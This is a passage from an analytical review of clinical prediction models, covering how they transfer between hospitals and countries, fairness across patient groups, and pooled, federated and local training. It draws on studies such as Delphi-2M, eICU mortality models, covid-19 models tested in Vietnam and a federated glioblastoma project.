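Their scaling study gave exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.69 for tokens. With ten times the computation, a developer using those exponents would make the model 2.2 times as large and train it on 4.9 times as many tokens, whereas Epic's formulas would increase both about 3.3 times. To find the best balance for their own records, developers will probably have to run their own small trials.

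One experiment comes close to testing whether foreign records help a target hospital. Sun and colleagues pretrained small models for 6 billion tokens each on different data, then trained them further to predict 11 diseases and tested them on American patients. The table gives averages over the diseases. The last column is the share of cases a model detects when it wrongly flags 1% of people without the disease.

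| Pretraining data | AUROC | Cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 34.3% |
| 6 billion different tokens from Taiwan | 0.898 | 36.6% |
| 100 million American tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.910 | 39.0% |
| 100 million American tokens, repeated 30 times, and 3 billion from Taiwan | 0.912 | 40.2% |

The mixture did better than repeating the American records alone, as Sun and colleagues emphasise, but the gain in AUROC was 0.002, and for kidney cancer, the rarest of the diseases, the AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.838. More strikingly, pretraining only on a small set of American records, repeated 60 times, prepared a model for American patients better than pretraining only on 60 times as many different tokens from Taiwan. Pretraining on Taiwanese records was still clearly better than no pretraining, so foreign data would be most useful to a hospital with hardly any of its own.

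The researchers also tested EHR-FM at Stanford on six diagnoses, including lupus and pancreatic cancer. For each disease, they gave it between 1 and 128 local examples of patients with the disease and the same number without it. EHR-FM generally did better than CLMBR, a model of similar size pretrained on 2.57 million of Stanford's own patients. This is the best evidence here that a model built on other health systems' records can compete with one built on local records. But the test involved some local adaptation, because EHR-FM learned from the Stanford examples before making its predictions. The two models also differ in design and amount of training data, so the result doesn't show that other health systems' records are as good as local ones.

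### A British model in Denmark

Unlike Comet, Delphi-2M has been tested on data from outside the source it was trained on. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained the model on data from 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project, to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past illnesses. They then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing any of its parameters.

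Shmatko and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of existing single-disease models, using a dataset with about one three-hundredth as many people as Comet's. They also found that the model had learned biases from its training data. Denmark is a fairly easy test for a British model, since both are wealthy northern European countries with national health services, and a list of past diseases transfers between countries more easily than Comet's detailed record of visits, tests and procedures. Epic could run a similar test with its existing data by training on American records alone and testing on patients in Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia.

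## Patients and regions that larger datasets did not serve equally

Most of the scores for Comet and its successor are averages over all patients, which can rise even if the model gets no better for some of them. Two earlier experiments showed signs of uneven effects. Training on Mayo Clinic X-rays lowered RAD-DINO's scores on Vietnamese images, and adding records from similar hospitals appeared to help the worst-served racial group at one American hospital and harm it at another. Whether more data would help such groups depends on why the model serves them badly.

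### Too few patients, different patterns, or different labels and care

A group may have too few members in the training data. Adding records from that group can fix this, and so can using a larger dataset with the same mix, since it contains more records from every group.

Rafferty and Rajan attribute their results by age to under-representation. Patients under 40 were a minority in all three chest X-ray datasets that recorded age, and they had the lowest F1, a score that combines precision and recall. But F1 also tends to fall where disease is rarer, and younger patients probably have less disease. Under-representation doesn't explain the results by sex, because the model did better for men in every dataset, although women make up half of PadChest.

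A second possibility is that the same measurement means something different in the group. Suppose a blood test result indicates a 30% risk of disease in the majority and a 10% risk in a minority, and is equally common in both. A model that cannot distinguish the groups, trained on data that are 95% majority, will learn a risk of 29%. Ten times as many patients in the same proportions will still give 29%. An equal mix gives 20%, which is wrong for both groups. Extra minority data help only if the model can also detect when the different pattern applies. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are a real example. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* cites evidence that they work less well for Black patients than for White ones.

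The labels may also be less accurate for one group. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using 192,090 mammograms and a model that identifies dense breast tissue. They deliberately mislabelled 30% of the patients in one of the two dense categories, but only on images from one manufacturer's machines. When they mislabelled Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the total, the model detected 75% of dense breasts on those images, down from 92%. Its detection rate hardly changed on images from the other manufacturers.

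By contrast, label errors in the largest group, the Hologic images that made up 89% of the total, did little harm if the researchers set the model's threshold on correctly labelled cases. When they set it on mislabelled cases, detection fell to 52% on Hologic images and also fell for the other two manufacturers. A small set of carefully checked cases can therefore make up for bad labels in the majority group, but it did little for Fujifilm, where detection was 75% with correct labels for the threshold and 73% without. More images with the same errors would not help in either case. Stanley and colleagues compared groups by machine and left demographic groups to future work.

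Differences in care can also affect what the records contain. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), which covers 78,475 hospital visits, laboratory results were available by three hours for 85% of White patients and 79% of Black patients. Among patients who had the outcome being predicted, the figures were 96% and 97%, so the gap was among patients who did not have it. A model that treats a missing test as a sign of low risk is learning partly from doctors' decisions about testing, and more records from the same hospitals would contain more of the same decisions.

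### Predicting deaths at 179 American hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, examined race and geography together. They used 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals in eICU and a logistic regression that predicts death in hospital from 14 facts about a patient's first 24 hours. They trained a model at each of the ten largest hospitals and tested it at the others, using 1,631 stays per hospital. They then grouped all 179 hospitals into four US regions, trained a model on each region and tested it on the others, using 5,000 stays per region.

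The study left race out of the model and used it only to check the results. It compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with everyone else. The gap in missed deaths is the difference between the two groups in the share of deaths that the model failed to flag. The table gives medians over all pairs of training and test sites.

| Measure | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
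| AUROC at the test site | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Change in AUROC from the training site | -0.018 | -0.001 |
| Calibration slope (1 is ideal) | 0.853 | 0.968 |
| Racial gap in missed deaths | 9.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Racial gap in calibration slope | 0.159 | 0.104 |

Pooling by region almost eliminated the loss of AUROC and removed most of the miscalibration. It also made results more consistent, with the middle half of the AUROCs running from 0.795 to 0.813 between regions, compared with 0.778 to 0.832 between hospitals. But the regional models were trained on three times as many patients, so the improvement may come as much from the amount of data as from its variety.

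Singh and colleagues conclude that pooling did not fix the racial disparities, but the gap in missed deaths shrank by more than half, and much of the remaining gap may be noise. Suppose 7% of patients die, a fifth of patients belong to the minority groups, and the model misses a quarter of deaths in both groups. A sample of 5,000 would then include about 70 minority deaths, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points. In a sample of 1,631 stays, the gap would typically be about 7 points. One of the largest regional gaps in the study, 8.1 points for a model moved from the Northeast to the West, has a confidence interval from -3.8 to 19.7.

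The study therefore doesn't show how large the true racial gaps were, or that they persisted after pooling. Its advice to check each group separately is still sound.

To find out what differed between hospitals, the researchers ran an algorithm that infers from the data which variables directly influence which others. All 14 inputs varied with the hospital, but the algorithm traced the variation to direct changes in eight of them: age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory measurements. The other six changed as a result. Region, size and teaching status accounted for only some of the differences between hospitals.

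Race had direct links to nine of the inputs, including blood pressure and whether the patient had come in for planned surgery. Four of the nine were also directly linked to the hospital. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that the relation between measurements and death differs by race from one hospital to the next. They caution that race may stand in for unequal access to care and other social conditions. The analysis explains why the data differ, but this is only a first step towards explaining why a model does worse. The size of the shift between two sites correlated only weakly with the loss of performance.

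### Demographic shortcuts in medical images

A model can infer a patient's age, sex or race from a chest X-ray, and could use these as shortcuts, as it does with the hospital. If enlarged hearts are rarer among young patients, for example, the model can estimate a lower risk for them and miss those who have one. More images from the same hospital would not discourage this, because the shortcut works there.

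In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, air around the lung or the absence of any finding. They measured how much demographic information a network had encoded by testing how well a simple classifier could predict age, race or sex from the network's internal representation. They then measured the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the network misses.

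Networks that encoded more demographic information had larger fairness gaps, with reported correlations from 0.59 to 0.82. The gaps were widest for age, at up to 30 percentage points. Separate networks for photographs of eyes and skin also encoded demographic information and had fairness gaps.

Special training methods closed many of these gaps at the training hospital with little loss of AUROC. One was GroupDRO, the method from the intensive care experiments, applied here to demographic groups. Another, DANN, trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's representation, and adjusts the first network until the second can no longer do so. However, among networks that detect the absence of any finding, those with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups.

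The researchers then tested the networks on a combination of five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. Fairness on MIMIC was a much less reliable predictor of fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and demographic attribute, networks that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the positive correlation was weak. But for the combination of fluid around the lung and age, the correlation was 0.98, so fairer networks on MIMIC also tended to be fairer elsewhere.

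In one example, a network trained on CheXpert wrongly classified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

A developer with no data from the new hospital therefore can't rely on choosing the network that is fairest on their own data. Choosing the network whose representation revealed least about demographics worked better on average across 42 combinations of outside dataset, finding and attribute. DANN, which removes that information, also gave the smallest average gaps between groups on outside data. These results are more encouraging than those of special algorithms in intensive care, but the intensive care experiments measured AUROC, not differences between groups.

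Yang and colleagues could test fairness by race on only one outside dataset, CheXpert, because the other four don't record race. They tested the eye and skin networks only on data from the same datasets used to train them. They also note that forcing equal results across groups can make results worse for everyone, and that some demographic information is medically relevant. Removing sex from a breast cancer model, for example, would remove information about a real cause of the disease.

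### From Britain to Vietnam

Training data can also leave out a whole country. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), by a different team led by Jenny Yang at Oxford, tested a British covid-19 detection model at two Vietnamese hospitals. The model uses vital signs and blood tests. It came from Oxford's hospitals, where the researchers matched each of 701 covid-19 patients with 20 patients from before the pandemic.

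A neural network that used only measurements available in both Britain and Vietnam had AUROCs of about 0.76 to 0.82 at four British hospital groups. It scored 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, which is close to guessing. The researchers then used the earliest 40% of patients at each Vietnamese hospital for local adaptation, half for training and half for choosing a threshold. The table gives AUROCs on the remaining 60%.

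| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British, unchanged | 0.562 | 0.489 |
| British, trained further on local patients | 0.707 | 0.650 |
| Trained on local patients only | 0.664 | 0.662 |

Records from about 360 local patients in Ho Chi Minh City and 320 in Hanoi were enough for a large improvement. Starting from the British model raised the AUROC by 0.043 in Ho Chi Minh City but made no detectable difference in Hanoi. The model adapted in Ho Chi Minh City scored 0.653 in Hanoi, as good as the model adapted in Hanoi, so Ho Chi Minh City's records were as useful to the Hanoi hospital as its own.

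Jenny Yang and colleagues did not test recalibration alone in Vietnam. It could not have helped much, because the unchanged model ranked patients there barely better than chance. In Ho Chi Minh City, the model caught 91% of covid-19 patients but correctly cleared only 14% of the others. The team's earlier study of the four British groups compared an unchanged model, a new threshold and further training, and further training worked best there too.

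The results exaggerate the effect of moving between countries. Both Vietnamese hospitals specialise in infectious disease, and their patients were in intensive care, whereas the British patients came through emergency departments. Covid-19 is harder to distinguish from bacterial pneumonia than from an injury such as a broken leg. Results might also have been poor at a British infectious disease unit.

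In a second study, *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) included Vietnamese patients in the training data from the start. They pooled data from the four British groups and the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, which supplied 1,092 of the 42,385 training patients (2.6%). They also used more blood measurements than in the first study and split patients at random instead of by date, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

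| Pooled model | All test patients | British groups | Ho Chi Minh City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.876 | 0.859–0.909 | 0.836 |
| Neural network | 0.866 | 0.853–0.901 | 0.723 |

The two methods had nearly equal overall AUROCs. The neural network did far worse in Ho Chi Minh City, but this barely affected the overall figure because the hospital there supplied only 1.1% of the test patients. A training method designed to equalise errors between hospitals raised the network's AUROC there to 0.781, but slightly reduced its overall performance.

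Even the better model's threshold did not suit the Vietnamese hospital. The model detected 99% of covid-19 patients there but correctly cleared only 16% of the rest. It ranked the patients well by risk, so a local threshold could have helped a great deal. Three quarters of the hospital's patients had covid-19, so it supplied about 28% of the pool's covid-19 cases despite its small size. The model may therefore have learned to identify patients from this hospital and predict covid-19 for nearly all of them, which would have contributed to the false alarms.

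Temperature and breathing rate differed most between the countries. Staff in Ho Chi Minh City used non-digital armpit thermometers, and the researchers suspect that on busy wards they did not always count breaths carefully. But a developer can't simply discard every measurement that differs between hospitals. Leaving out temperature raised the neural network's AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City from 0.723 to 0.768, while leaving out breathing rate lowered it to 0.694 because breathing rate was also the most informative measurement.

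### Changing a group's share step by step

In *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much representation matters by varying only the racial mix of the training data. They used data from 101 White and 104 Black Americans with type 1 diabetes who wore glucose sensors for up to 12 weeks. For each person, they trained 11 models, each on 100 other participants, with the White share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Each model predicted the person's glucose an hour ahead. The researchers then trained each model further on that person's own earlier readings.

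The table gives the typical error in mmol/L, after smoothing the results with a straight line and adjusting for age and sex.

| Training participants | White, shared model | Black, shared model | White, after own data | Black, after own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Black | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| Half and half | 2.03 | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| All White | 2.01 | 2.06 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

Each group did slightly better with more of its own members in the training data. Changing the training data from all Black to all White participants widened the gap between the groups by 0.04 mmol/L, which was statistically significant but, according to Thomsen and colleagues, probably too small to matter clinically. The remaining difference was no longer significant after further training on each person's own data. But models trained only on one person's readings did worse than assuming that glucose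 would stay the same for an hour, with errors of 2.54 for White and 2.63 for Black participants.

In the shared models, errors were 0.48 mmol/L higher for children than for adults, about twelve times the effect of changing the racial mix from one extreme to the other. The researchers didn't vary the share of children, so it isn't known whether including more children would have helped.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, asked why some groups benefit from a larger share of the training data and others don't. They also varied a group's share in 11 steps, from 0% to 100%, and kept the total fixed. A network trained to detect fluid around the lung on MIMIC X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether its final training included only older patients or none. In a skin lesion task, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower if the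 final training had included none from that source.

Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit: how rare the group was in earlier training, how badly the model served it, and how uneven its disease rate was. What did predict it was how far apart the groups lay in the model's internal representation, comparing patients with the same diagnosis. Alloula and colleagues prove a limit for the case where only the last layer of the network changes:

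change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

ε is the distance between the groups, from 0 when the model represents them identically to 1 when they don't overlap at all. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by 0.01 between two training mixes, accuracy for either group can differ by at most 0.05. A developer can estimate ε before collecting new data.

In tests with two radiology foundation models, one of them a version of RAD-DINO, balancing the data by race or sex had little effect. Balancing by imaging procedure or by the angle of the X-ray raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. This fits earlier experimental evidence that differences in equipment and practice can be large obstacles. The models' earlier training data had already included every group, so the results don't show that a group can safely be left out. When Alloula and colleagues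 trained networks from scratch or retrained all their layers, the effects were up to ten times as large. The groups were also broad, so a result for White and non-White patients may not hold for a particular minority.

*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* tested models that outline the prostate on scans. The models worked best for both Black and White patients when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Only the model trained without any Black patients worked significantly better for White patients than for Black patients. The test set had only 32 matched pairs of patients, so the study could have missed smaller differences.

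All three studies replaced patients from one group with patients from another. A hospital network that adds minority patients without removing anyone else would have less reason to expect losses for the majority, but none of the three studies tested that case.

### Representation and local adaptation

People who prioritise representative data can cite *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, which reports that AI was more accurate than human practitioners in the country or city where it was developed (82.9% against 77.3%), but not elsewhere (74.1% against 76.3%). *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* criticises the export of unrepresentative models to the Global South and warns that a high average score can hide errors that delay care for people who already get too little of it. A hospital without digital records or technical staff may also be unable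 to adapt a model, so it depends on developers elsewhere having included patients like its own in the training data.

Hospitals have reason to test and adapt models locally, because including their patients in the pooled training data doesn't guarantee good results there. The pooled covid-19 models were trained on data from more than a thousand patients in Ho Chi Minh City, yet still raised false alarms for most patients there without the disease. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that models that were fair at the training hospital were often less fair elsewhere, and recommend that hospitals keep monitoring results for each patient group after they start using a model. When they wrote, in 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI on outside data. Local checks can also reveal errors caused by a hospital's thermometers or labelling habits, which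 data from elsewhere would not correct.

On this evidence, local testing deserves priority wherever a hospital can do it, because it can detect poor results whatever their cause, while more representative training data mainly helps when a group has too few patients in the dataset. The two approaches overlap, however, because the British model improved in Vietnam when data from a few hundred patients in an under-represented population were added at the end of training rather than the beginning.

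Local testing is also limited by small numbers of patients. One of the ten hospitals in Singh's study had only 74 patients from the minority groups. At a death rate of 7%, about five of them would have died, far too few to tell whether the model misses more deaths among them than among other patients. Such a hospital would have to combine its test results with those of other hospitals, even if it trained its model alone.

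## Local, pooled and federated training in three American health systems

A hospital that wants a model suited to its own patients can train one alone, take one from elsewhere or train one jointly with other hospitals. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, compared these options on 122,251 intensive care hospitalisations from three American health systems. They could also combine the records in one place, which is often impossible in studies of federated training. This let them measure how much a hospital loses by exchanging model weights instead of patient records.

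### Three health systems in one format

The records come from the University of Chicago (22,000 patients), Northwestern Medicine, also in the Chicago area (65,756), and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (34,495), the source of MIMIC-IV. African Americans make up 55% of patients at the University of Chicago, 12% at Northwestern and 7% in Boston. Experts had translated all three sets of records into the Common Longitudinal ICU Data Format, which gives each test, drug and vital sign the same name at every site, so mismatched codes probably explain little of the difference between sites.

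The main model is a generative event model that, like Epic's much larger one, learns by predicting the next token in a patient's record. Burkhart and colleagues gave the trained model the record of each patient's first 24 hours and took the list of numbers it produced to represent that patient. They then fitted a logistic regression on those numbers to predict each outcome, rather than having the model simulate the patient's future.

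The 12 outcomes were death, mechanical ventilation, continuous dialysis, drugs to raise blood pressure, high and low blood pressure, a fast heart rate, severe anaemia, and very high or low sodium or potassium. For every outcome except death, the test left out patients who had it in the first 24 hours.

The researchers trained one version of the event model with a single pass through the records and another with five passes and extra measures against overfitting. For comparison, they trained a plain logistic regression and LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. The table gives AUROCs averaged over outcomes and health systems.

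| Model | Trained locally | Trained at another system | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Event model, one pass | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| Event model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

The type of model affected performance at other health systems far more than pooling data affected local performance. When a system used another system's model instead of its own, AUROC fell by about 0.08 with LightGBM and by 0.025 with the five-pass event model. When both models came from elsewhere, the event model's AUROC was 0.070 higher than LightGBM's. Pooling raised local AUROC by only 0.006 for the event model and 0.002 for LightGBM.

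The comparison may be biased towards the event model. Burkhart and colleagues write that they fitted the final classifiers on "each respective training set", which seems to mean the training patients of the hospital being tested. If so, a transferred event model was partly adapted to the new hospital, while a transferred LightGBM model was not. The results for low blood pressure fit this reading. An event model trained in Chicago had an AUROC of 0.773 there and 0.825 in Boston, where the outcome was easier to predict. LightGBM's AUROC fell from 0.770 in Chicago to 0.664 in Boston. Refitting a small classifier is easy, so the event model's advantage would still be useful in practice, but it would not show how the model performs at a hospital with no labelled cases.

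### What Chicago gained from 5.6 times as many patients

Pooling data from all three systems raised the five-pass model's AUROC at the University of Chicago by only 0.004, from 0.801 to 0.805. Chicago had the fewest patients and so apparently the most to gain, and pooling gave it 5.6 times as many to train on. The margin of error on each score is about 0.014, so the true effect could be zero or several times larger than the measured gain.

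Pooling gave Chicago 3.6 times as many training tokens, a smaller increase than in patients, because Chicago's own training records average 3,900 tokens per patient, twice as many as Boston's.

A few rare outcomes also lower the average gain. Pooling reduced the AUROC for very low sodium from 0.868 to 0.835, but only about nine of Chicago's roughly 4,400 test patients had it, if it is as common there as in the three systems together (0.2%). Without the three outcomes that affect fewer than 1% of patients, the average gain is about 0.010. Pooling also raised AUPRC in Chicago from 0.365 to 0.388, so it probably did help there, but only modestly for so much extra data.

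Pooling looks more useful with a single pass, where it raised Chicago's AUROC from 0.770 to 0.790. But one pass through the pooled records is 3.6 times as much training as one pass through Chicago's own. Five passes through Chicago's records (about 300 million tokens, compared with 214 million for one pass through the pool) gave an AUROC of 0.801. Some of the apparent benefit of outside records may therefore come from longer training, although the five-pass version also had the measures against overfitting.

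With the five-pass model, pooling helped Northwestern, the largest system, the most, with a gain of 0.009. LightGBM trained on the pool also improved there, by 0.011, but did slightly worse in Chicago and Boston. If a shortage of patients had been the main problem, the smallest system should have gained the most.

### Federated averaging

The usual method of federated training is federated averaging:

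1. A central server sends every hospital the same starting weights.
2. Each hospital trains its copy of the model on its own records.
3. The hospitals send their new weights to the server, but no records.
4. The server averages the weights and sends the result back as the starting point for the next round.

As Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, the standard method counts each hospital in proportion to the size of its dataset. If hospital k has n_k of the n patients and its training produces the weight w_k, the shared weight is

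w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

If each site counted in proportion to its patients, Chicago would count for 18%, Northwestern for 54% and Boston for 28%. Suppose that after one round one of the model's weights is 0.40 in Chicago, 0.10 at Northwestern and 0.20 in Boston. The server would set it to 0.18 × 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.20, or about 0.18, which is much closer to Northwestern's value than to Chicago's. The server does this for all 77 million weights.

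Averaging can go wrong when hospitals have different patients, because each hospital's training changes its copy of the model differently. The longer the hospitals train between averages, the more their copies diverge, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. Averaging more often limits the divergence but requires more communication.

Burkhart and colleagues kept the total training at one pass through each health system's records and varied the number of rounds. With ten rounds, each system trained on a tenth of its records before each averaging step, while with one round, each trained on all its records before the server averaged the results once.

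| Rounds | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.308 |
| 10 | 0.781 | 0.308 |
| 50 | 0.781 | 0.307 |

Nearly all the improvement came within five to ten rounds, so hospitals would only have to exchange weights a few times. Averaging the weights once, at the end of training, did no better than using an event model from one other system, which scored 0.768.

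### Did federated training keep the benefit of pooling?

Burkhart and colleagues conclude that federated training preserves most of the performance of pooled training. The table compares AUROCs for event models trained with one pass over the data, with the federated models trained in ten rounds. The federated version with momentum carries part of each round's change into the next.

| Training | Chicago | Northwestern | Boston |
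|---|---|---|---|
| Local records only | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Federated averaging | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Federated averaging with momentum | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Pooled records | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |

The federated models scored 0.010 to 0.024 below the pooled one. That loss is small in absolute terms, so the claim is correct, but pooling had raised scores by only 0.008 to 0.020 over local training. Federated training lost about as much as pooling had gained, and in Boston it lost more. A hospital with all of its own records available would have done about as well training a model alone.

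Burkhart and colleagues acknowledge that the federated models did not consistently beat local ones. They argue that the main obstacle is using other hospitals' records to improve a model for a particular hospital, since even pooling helped little. This is convincing for the five-pass model, where pooling added only 0.006, but less so for the one-pass models, where pooling had a clearer benefit that federated training did not match. Burkhart and colleagues did not report a federated model with five passes, so it isn't known whether longer training would have let federated training match pooling.

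The method of combining weights also matters. A third method, FedAdam, adapts the size of each weight's change on the server, and its AUROCs were 0.132 to 0.168 below the pooled model's. Zenk and colleagues ran a contest that simulated federated training with brain scans from 23 sites. To combine the sites' models, most teams used dataset size and other information, such as how far a site's model had moved from the average. Several teams trained at only some of the sites in each round. Some of these changes improved on plain averaging, but the teams' experiments differed too much to identify a best method.

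Three health systems are also few for federated training, which usually involves more. Burkhart and colleagues plan to test whether adding sites helps.

### When local training catches up

The comparisons so far are for hospitals with thousands of patients to train on. Burkhart and colleagues also trained local event models on increasing numbers of patients and compared each with a federated model trained on the other two systems. The federated model generally did better when there were few local patients. Local training became competitive after roughly 3,000 patients, though the number varied between systems and was sometimes higher for AUPRC than for AUROC.

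Chicago's 22,000 patients came from seven years of admissions, so a system of that size would collect 3,000 in about a year. A small unit with 300 eligible patients a year would need ten years to collect as many, and its early records might be out of date by then. The shared model is therefore most useful to small hospitals and to those that have only recently begun keeping usable records.

This fits the earlier results from eICU, where a local model still performed worse than a multi-centre one after training on 2,400 patients. But the threshold of 3,000 depends on the kind of model, the outcomes and the amount of data used to train the shared model. The comparison also treats shared and local training as alternatives, but a hospital can start with a shared model and train it further on its own data.

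### Retraining in Leiden and Washington

Studies of models already built for hospital use also show large gains from local data. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (de Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) tested a certified commercial model at Leiden's university hospital in the Netherlands. The model estimates the risk that a patient will return to intensive care or die within a week of leaving it, and its developers had trained it in Amsterdam. Its AUROC was 0.78 in Amsterdam but 0.72 in Leiden, even though the two hospitals are in the same country and treat similar patients.

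The researchers then trained a new version on Leiden's records with the same method, which raised the AUROC to 0.79. Records from 2011 to 2015 were enough for this, and adding two more years did not improve it. Leiden had 10,052 admissions over nine years, so perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 came from the first five, which is broadly consistent with a threshold of several thousand.

Local records may not explain all of the improvement, because the Leiden version also used new inputs, including the patient's specialty and more measures of how ill the patient was. De Hond and colleagues did not test the old inputs alone on Leiden's patients or train a model on both hospitals' records. Here too, results varied between patient groups. The AUROC was 0.79 for surgical patients but 0.62 for internal medicine patients (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.79).

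*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reported a far wider gap for children's intensive care models. At the new hospital, in Washington, DC, the multi-institution models had AUROCs of 0.493 to 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while models trained on the hospital's own records scored 0.906 to 0.944. At the usual 50% cutoff, the multi-institution models flagged fewer than 1% of the periods in which a child was in intensive care.

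The local scores probably make the task look easier than it is. Children rarely move between an ordinary ward and intensive care, so a model can do well by using a child's drugs and vital signs to recognise where the child already is. Among children who did move from a ward to intensive care, the local models were right 73% to 81% of the time, at a cutoff chosen to catch 95% of intensive care periods. That is still useful, but less impressive than an AUROC above 0.9 suggests.

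### Taking a Stanford model to Toronto and Boston

Retraining from scratch discards whatever the outside model had learned. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested the alternative of adapting an existing model. They used CLMBR, Stanford's event model, at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital from the three-system study.

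The researchers first used the Stanford model unchanged, fitting only small classifiers to local cases. They then trained the model further on each hospital's records before fitting the classifiers. The table gives average AUROCs over eight outcomes, including death, readmission and abnormal laboratory results.

| Model | SickKids | Beth Israel Deaconess |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, local records | 0.855 | 0.807 |
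| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, trained further on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Event model trained from scratch on local records | about 0.90 | about 0.85 |

The unchanged model's lead over LightGBM could be due to chance, but the further-trained model's lead was significant at both hospitals. With all the local records available, starting from the Stanford model gave about the same result as starting from scratch, so outside data did not improve the best performance, much as in the three-system study.

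Hospitals did, however, need less data to reach that ceiling. Further training on 10% of SickKids' patients, or 40% of Boston's, gave results that did not differ significantly from those of a local model trained on all of the hospital's patients. It was also 58% to 70% faster. Even so, 10% of SickKids' patients is well over 100,000 people, far more than the 3,000 at which local training caught up in the three-system study.

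The two figures measure different things. One is the point at which a local model matches a shared one, and the other is the amount of data needed to match the best local model. Patient counts are also a poor way to compare hospitals' data, because SickKids' training records contain about 60 coded events per patient and Boston's about 620. The Stanford model was also trained on far more data than a federated model from two intensive care systems, so a local model might need more data to match it. Matching a model like Epic's could require even more.

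Guo and colleagues also found that after further training on local records, the Stanford model needed only 128 labelled examples per outcome to match a LightGBM model trained on all the labelled examples. This saves a great deal of labelling work for common outcomes. But half of the 128 are meant to be patients who had the outcome, so a hospital still needs many patients when the outcome is rare. At SickKids, 92 of 37,960 inpatients had very low sodium, and at that rate a hospital would need about 26,000 admissions to find 64 such children.

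### A rare brain tumour at 71 sites

The case for combining data is strongest when no hospital can collect enough patients alone. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, for example, affects about three in 100,000 people. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a study of anal cancer, points out that laboratory tests now divide common cancers into many rarer types, so more diseases may become too rare for one hospital to collect enough patients.

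*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a federation covering 6,314 glioblastoma patients at 71 sites on six continents. The model outlines three regions of the tumour on MRI scans, which helps doctors plan surgery and radiotherapy. The researchers scored it by the overlap between its outlines and the experts', where 1 is a perfect match. Six of the sites, with 590 patients, contributed no training data and served as unseen hospitals.

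Training began with a model built on public scans of 231 patients and continued across the federation. At the participating sites, the overlap for the tumour core, the part that surgeons aim to remove, rose by a third, from 0.62 to about 0.82. At the unseen sites, scores rose by 15% to 27%, depending on the tumour region. These gains are much larger than any in the three-system study, probably in part because the starting model was trained on so few patients.

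An intermediate model trained on data from 2,471 patients was far better than the first one on unseen patients, but the final model, trained on data from more than twice as many, was not significantly better than the intermediate one. By then the model disagreed with the experts no more than experts disagree with one another, so the test could detect little further improvement.

Pati and colleagues also trained a separate model at each of the four largest sites, starting from the public model, and combined the four models' predictions. The combination's performance did not differ significantly from that of the federation's final model. Four specialist centres with over 200 patients each could have achieved nearly as much with far less coordination. But they would still have had to share their models, and few hospitals see that many patients with this disease.

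The study did not compare federated with pooled training on the full set of scans, which had to stay at the hospitals. In the group's earlier simulations on the same task, there was almost no difference between the two. Federated training fell further behind pooled training in the three-system study, but the tasks and models differ too much between the studies to say why.

Keeping scans at each hospital also makes mistakes harder to find. One site supplied faulty outlines for its 46 patients, and the organisers noticed only after training finished. The errors did not seem to harm the shared model, probably because the site was so small. In later work on the same type of tumour, Zenk and colleagues inspected 1,201 test cases and found major errors in the experts' outlines for 125 of them.

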